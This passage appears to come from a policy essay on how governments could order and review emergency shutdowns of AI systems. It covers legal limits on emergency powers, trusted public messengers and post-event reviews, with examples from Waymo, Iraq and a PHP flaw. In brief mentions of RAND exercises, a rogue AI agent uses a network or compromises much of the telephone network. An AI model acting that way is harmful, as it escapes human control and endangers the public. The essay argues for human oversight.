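
The DMV took five days to act after the second Waymo incident, but California has also prepared for faster decisions. Under the April rules, local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Because the rules establish this authority in advance, nobody has to argue about it during an emergency. By contrast, the June order against Anthropic used export controls in a new way.

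A government could abuse emergency powers over data centres and networks. A president might close the data centres of a company that had criticised him, or isolate a network just before an election and say that a rogue agent was using it. If his supporters rallied behind him, public opinion would do little to restrain him. Players in two runs of RAND's exercise discussed civil rights when they considered building shutdown switches into large numbers of products.

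Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. *Public Beliefs about the Role of Military Force* (Maxey, 2025) argues that the early surges of support for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq allowed institutional changes that were hard to reverse. In October 2002 Congress authorised Bush to use force against Iraq as he thought necessary, and the authorisation was still in effect more than 20 years later.

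This is a good reason to limit the powers, but a weaker reason to have none. Without a suitable law, a frightened government would probably stretch an old one, with no agreed limits. Legislators could instead list the measures officials may take, require them to publish their reasons quickly, and make each order expire within days unless a court extends it. The DMV's order stayed out of public view for six days, which would be far too long for a shutdown that affected hospitals.

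An expiry date could end a shutdown while the danger remained. That risk is probably worth taking, since officials with good evidence should be able to persuade a court within a week, and a leader trying to misuse the power would find persuading one harder. But the court would need judges who could hear the case at short notice and experts to help them understand it.

#### Prepared messages from trusted speakers

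The right speaker can help reach people who distrust the president. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state and one of the administration's most popular figures, made the case against Iraq at the United Nations. Pew Research Center found that 61% of Americans thought Powell had clearly explained why the United States might use force, compared with 52% for Bush. Among people who opposed the use of force, 39% said this of Powell, about twice the share who said it of Bush.

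But Powell was wrong about the weapons. A trusted speaker can help a government mislead people as easily as inform them, so the speakers in an AI emergency should be free to examine the evidence and disagree in public. If the speakers are independent experts, governments and companies would have to arrange in advance for the experts to see the developer's records.

Officials also need somewhere to publish their advice. In October Australia's cyber security agency took down cyber.gov.au, the site that carried its guidance on the PHP flaws. One of RAND's groups worried that a rogue AI might also compromise much of the telephone network. Radio stations and local officials could pass on a short message if they already knew who was allowed to issue it.

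The message should give people something useful to do. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that the real problem in October was poor information, which left people unable to judge their own risk. In an AI emergency, officials could tell people which products might be affected and how to disconnect their own devices, and ask them not to damage anyone else's. Officials should also say how sure they are and when they will next have news. If they first announce only a one-in-four chance of danger, they will be harder to accuse of raising a false alarm if the danger turns out not to be real.

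#### Review afterwards

If leaders shut down AI systems that each have a 25% chance of being dangerous, about three in four shutdowns will be false alarms, even if every decision is reasonable. A good review would judge each decision on the evidence available when the leader made it. That standard could reduce the blame for a reasonable false alarm without excusing a careless one.

Reviews can also reveal causes that nobody had time to look for during the emergency. In its own review, the PHP Foundation admitted that its team had known about the problem for two years and had made management mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to maintain software that much of the internet depends on, a staffing problem that taking websites offline could not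 have fixed.

Reviewers of an AI shutdown should start work while it is still in force, with the power to recommend ending it, because a later review may come too late to affect the decision. In the case of Iraq, investigators did not establish that the government's main claims were false until after the invasion. The reviewers should also report again some months later, because evidence can take time to emerge. A review on 26 October would have found little sign of successful attacks, but researchers documented serious ones later.

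Investigators should examine cases in which officials considered a shutdown and decided against it, as well as shutdowns that went ahead. Otherwise, officials would learn that the easiest way to avoid an investigation is to wait.
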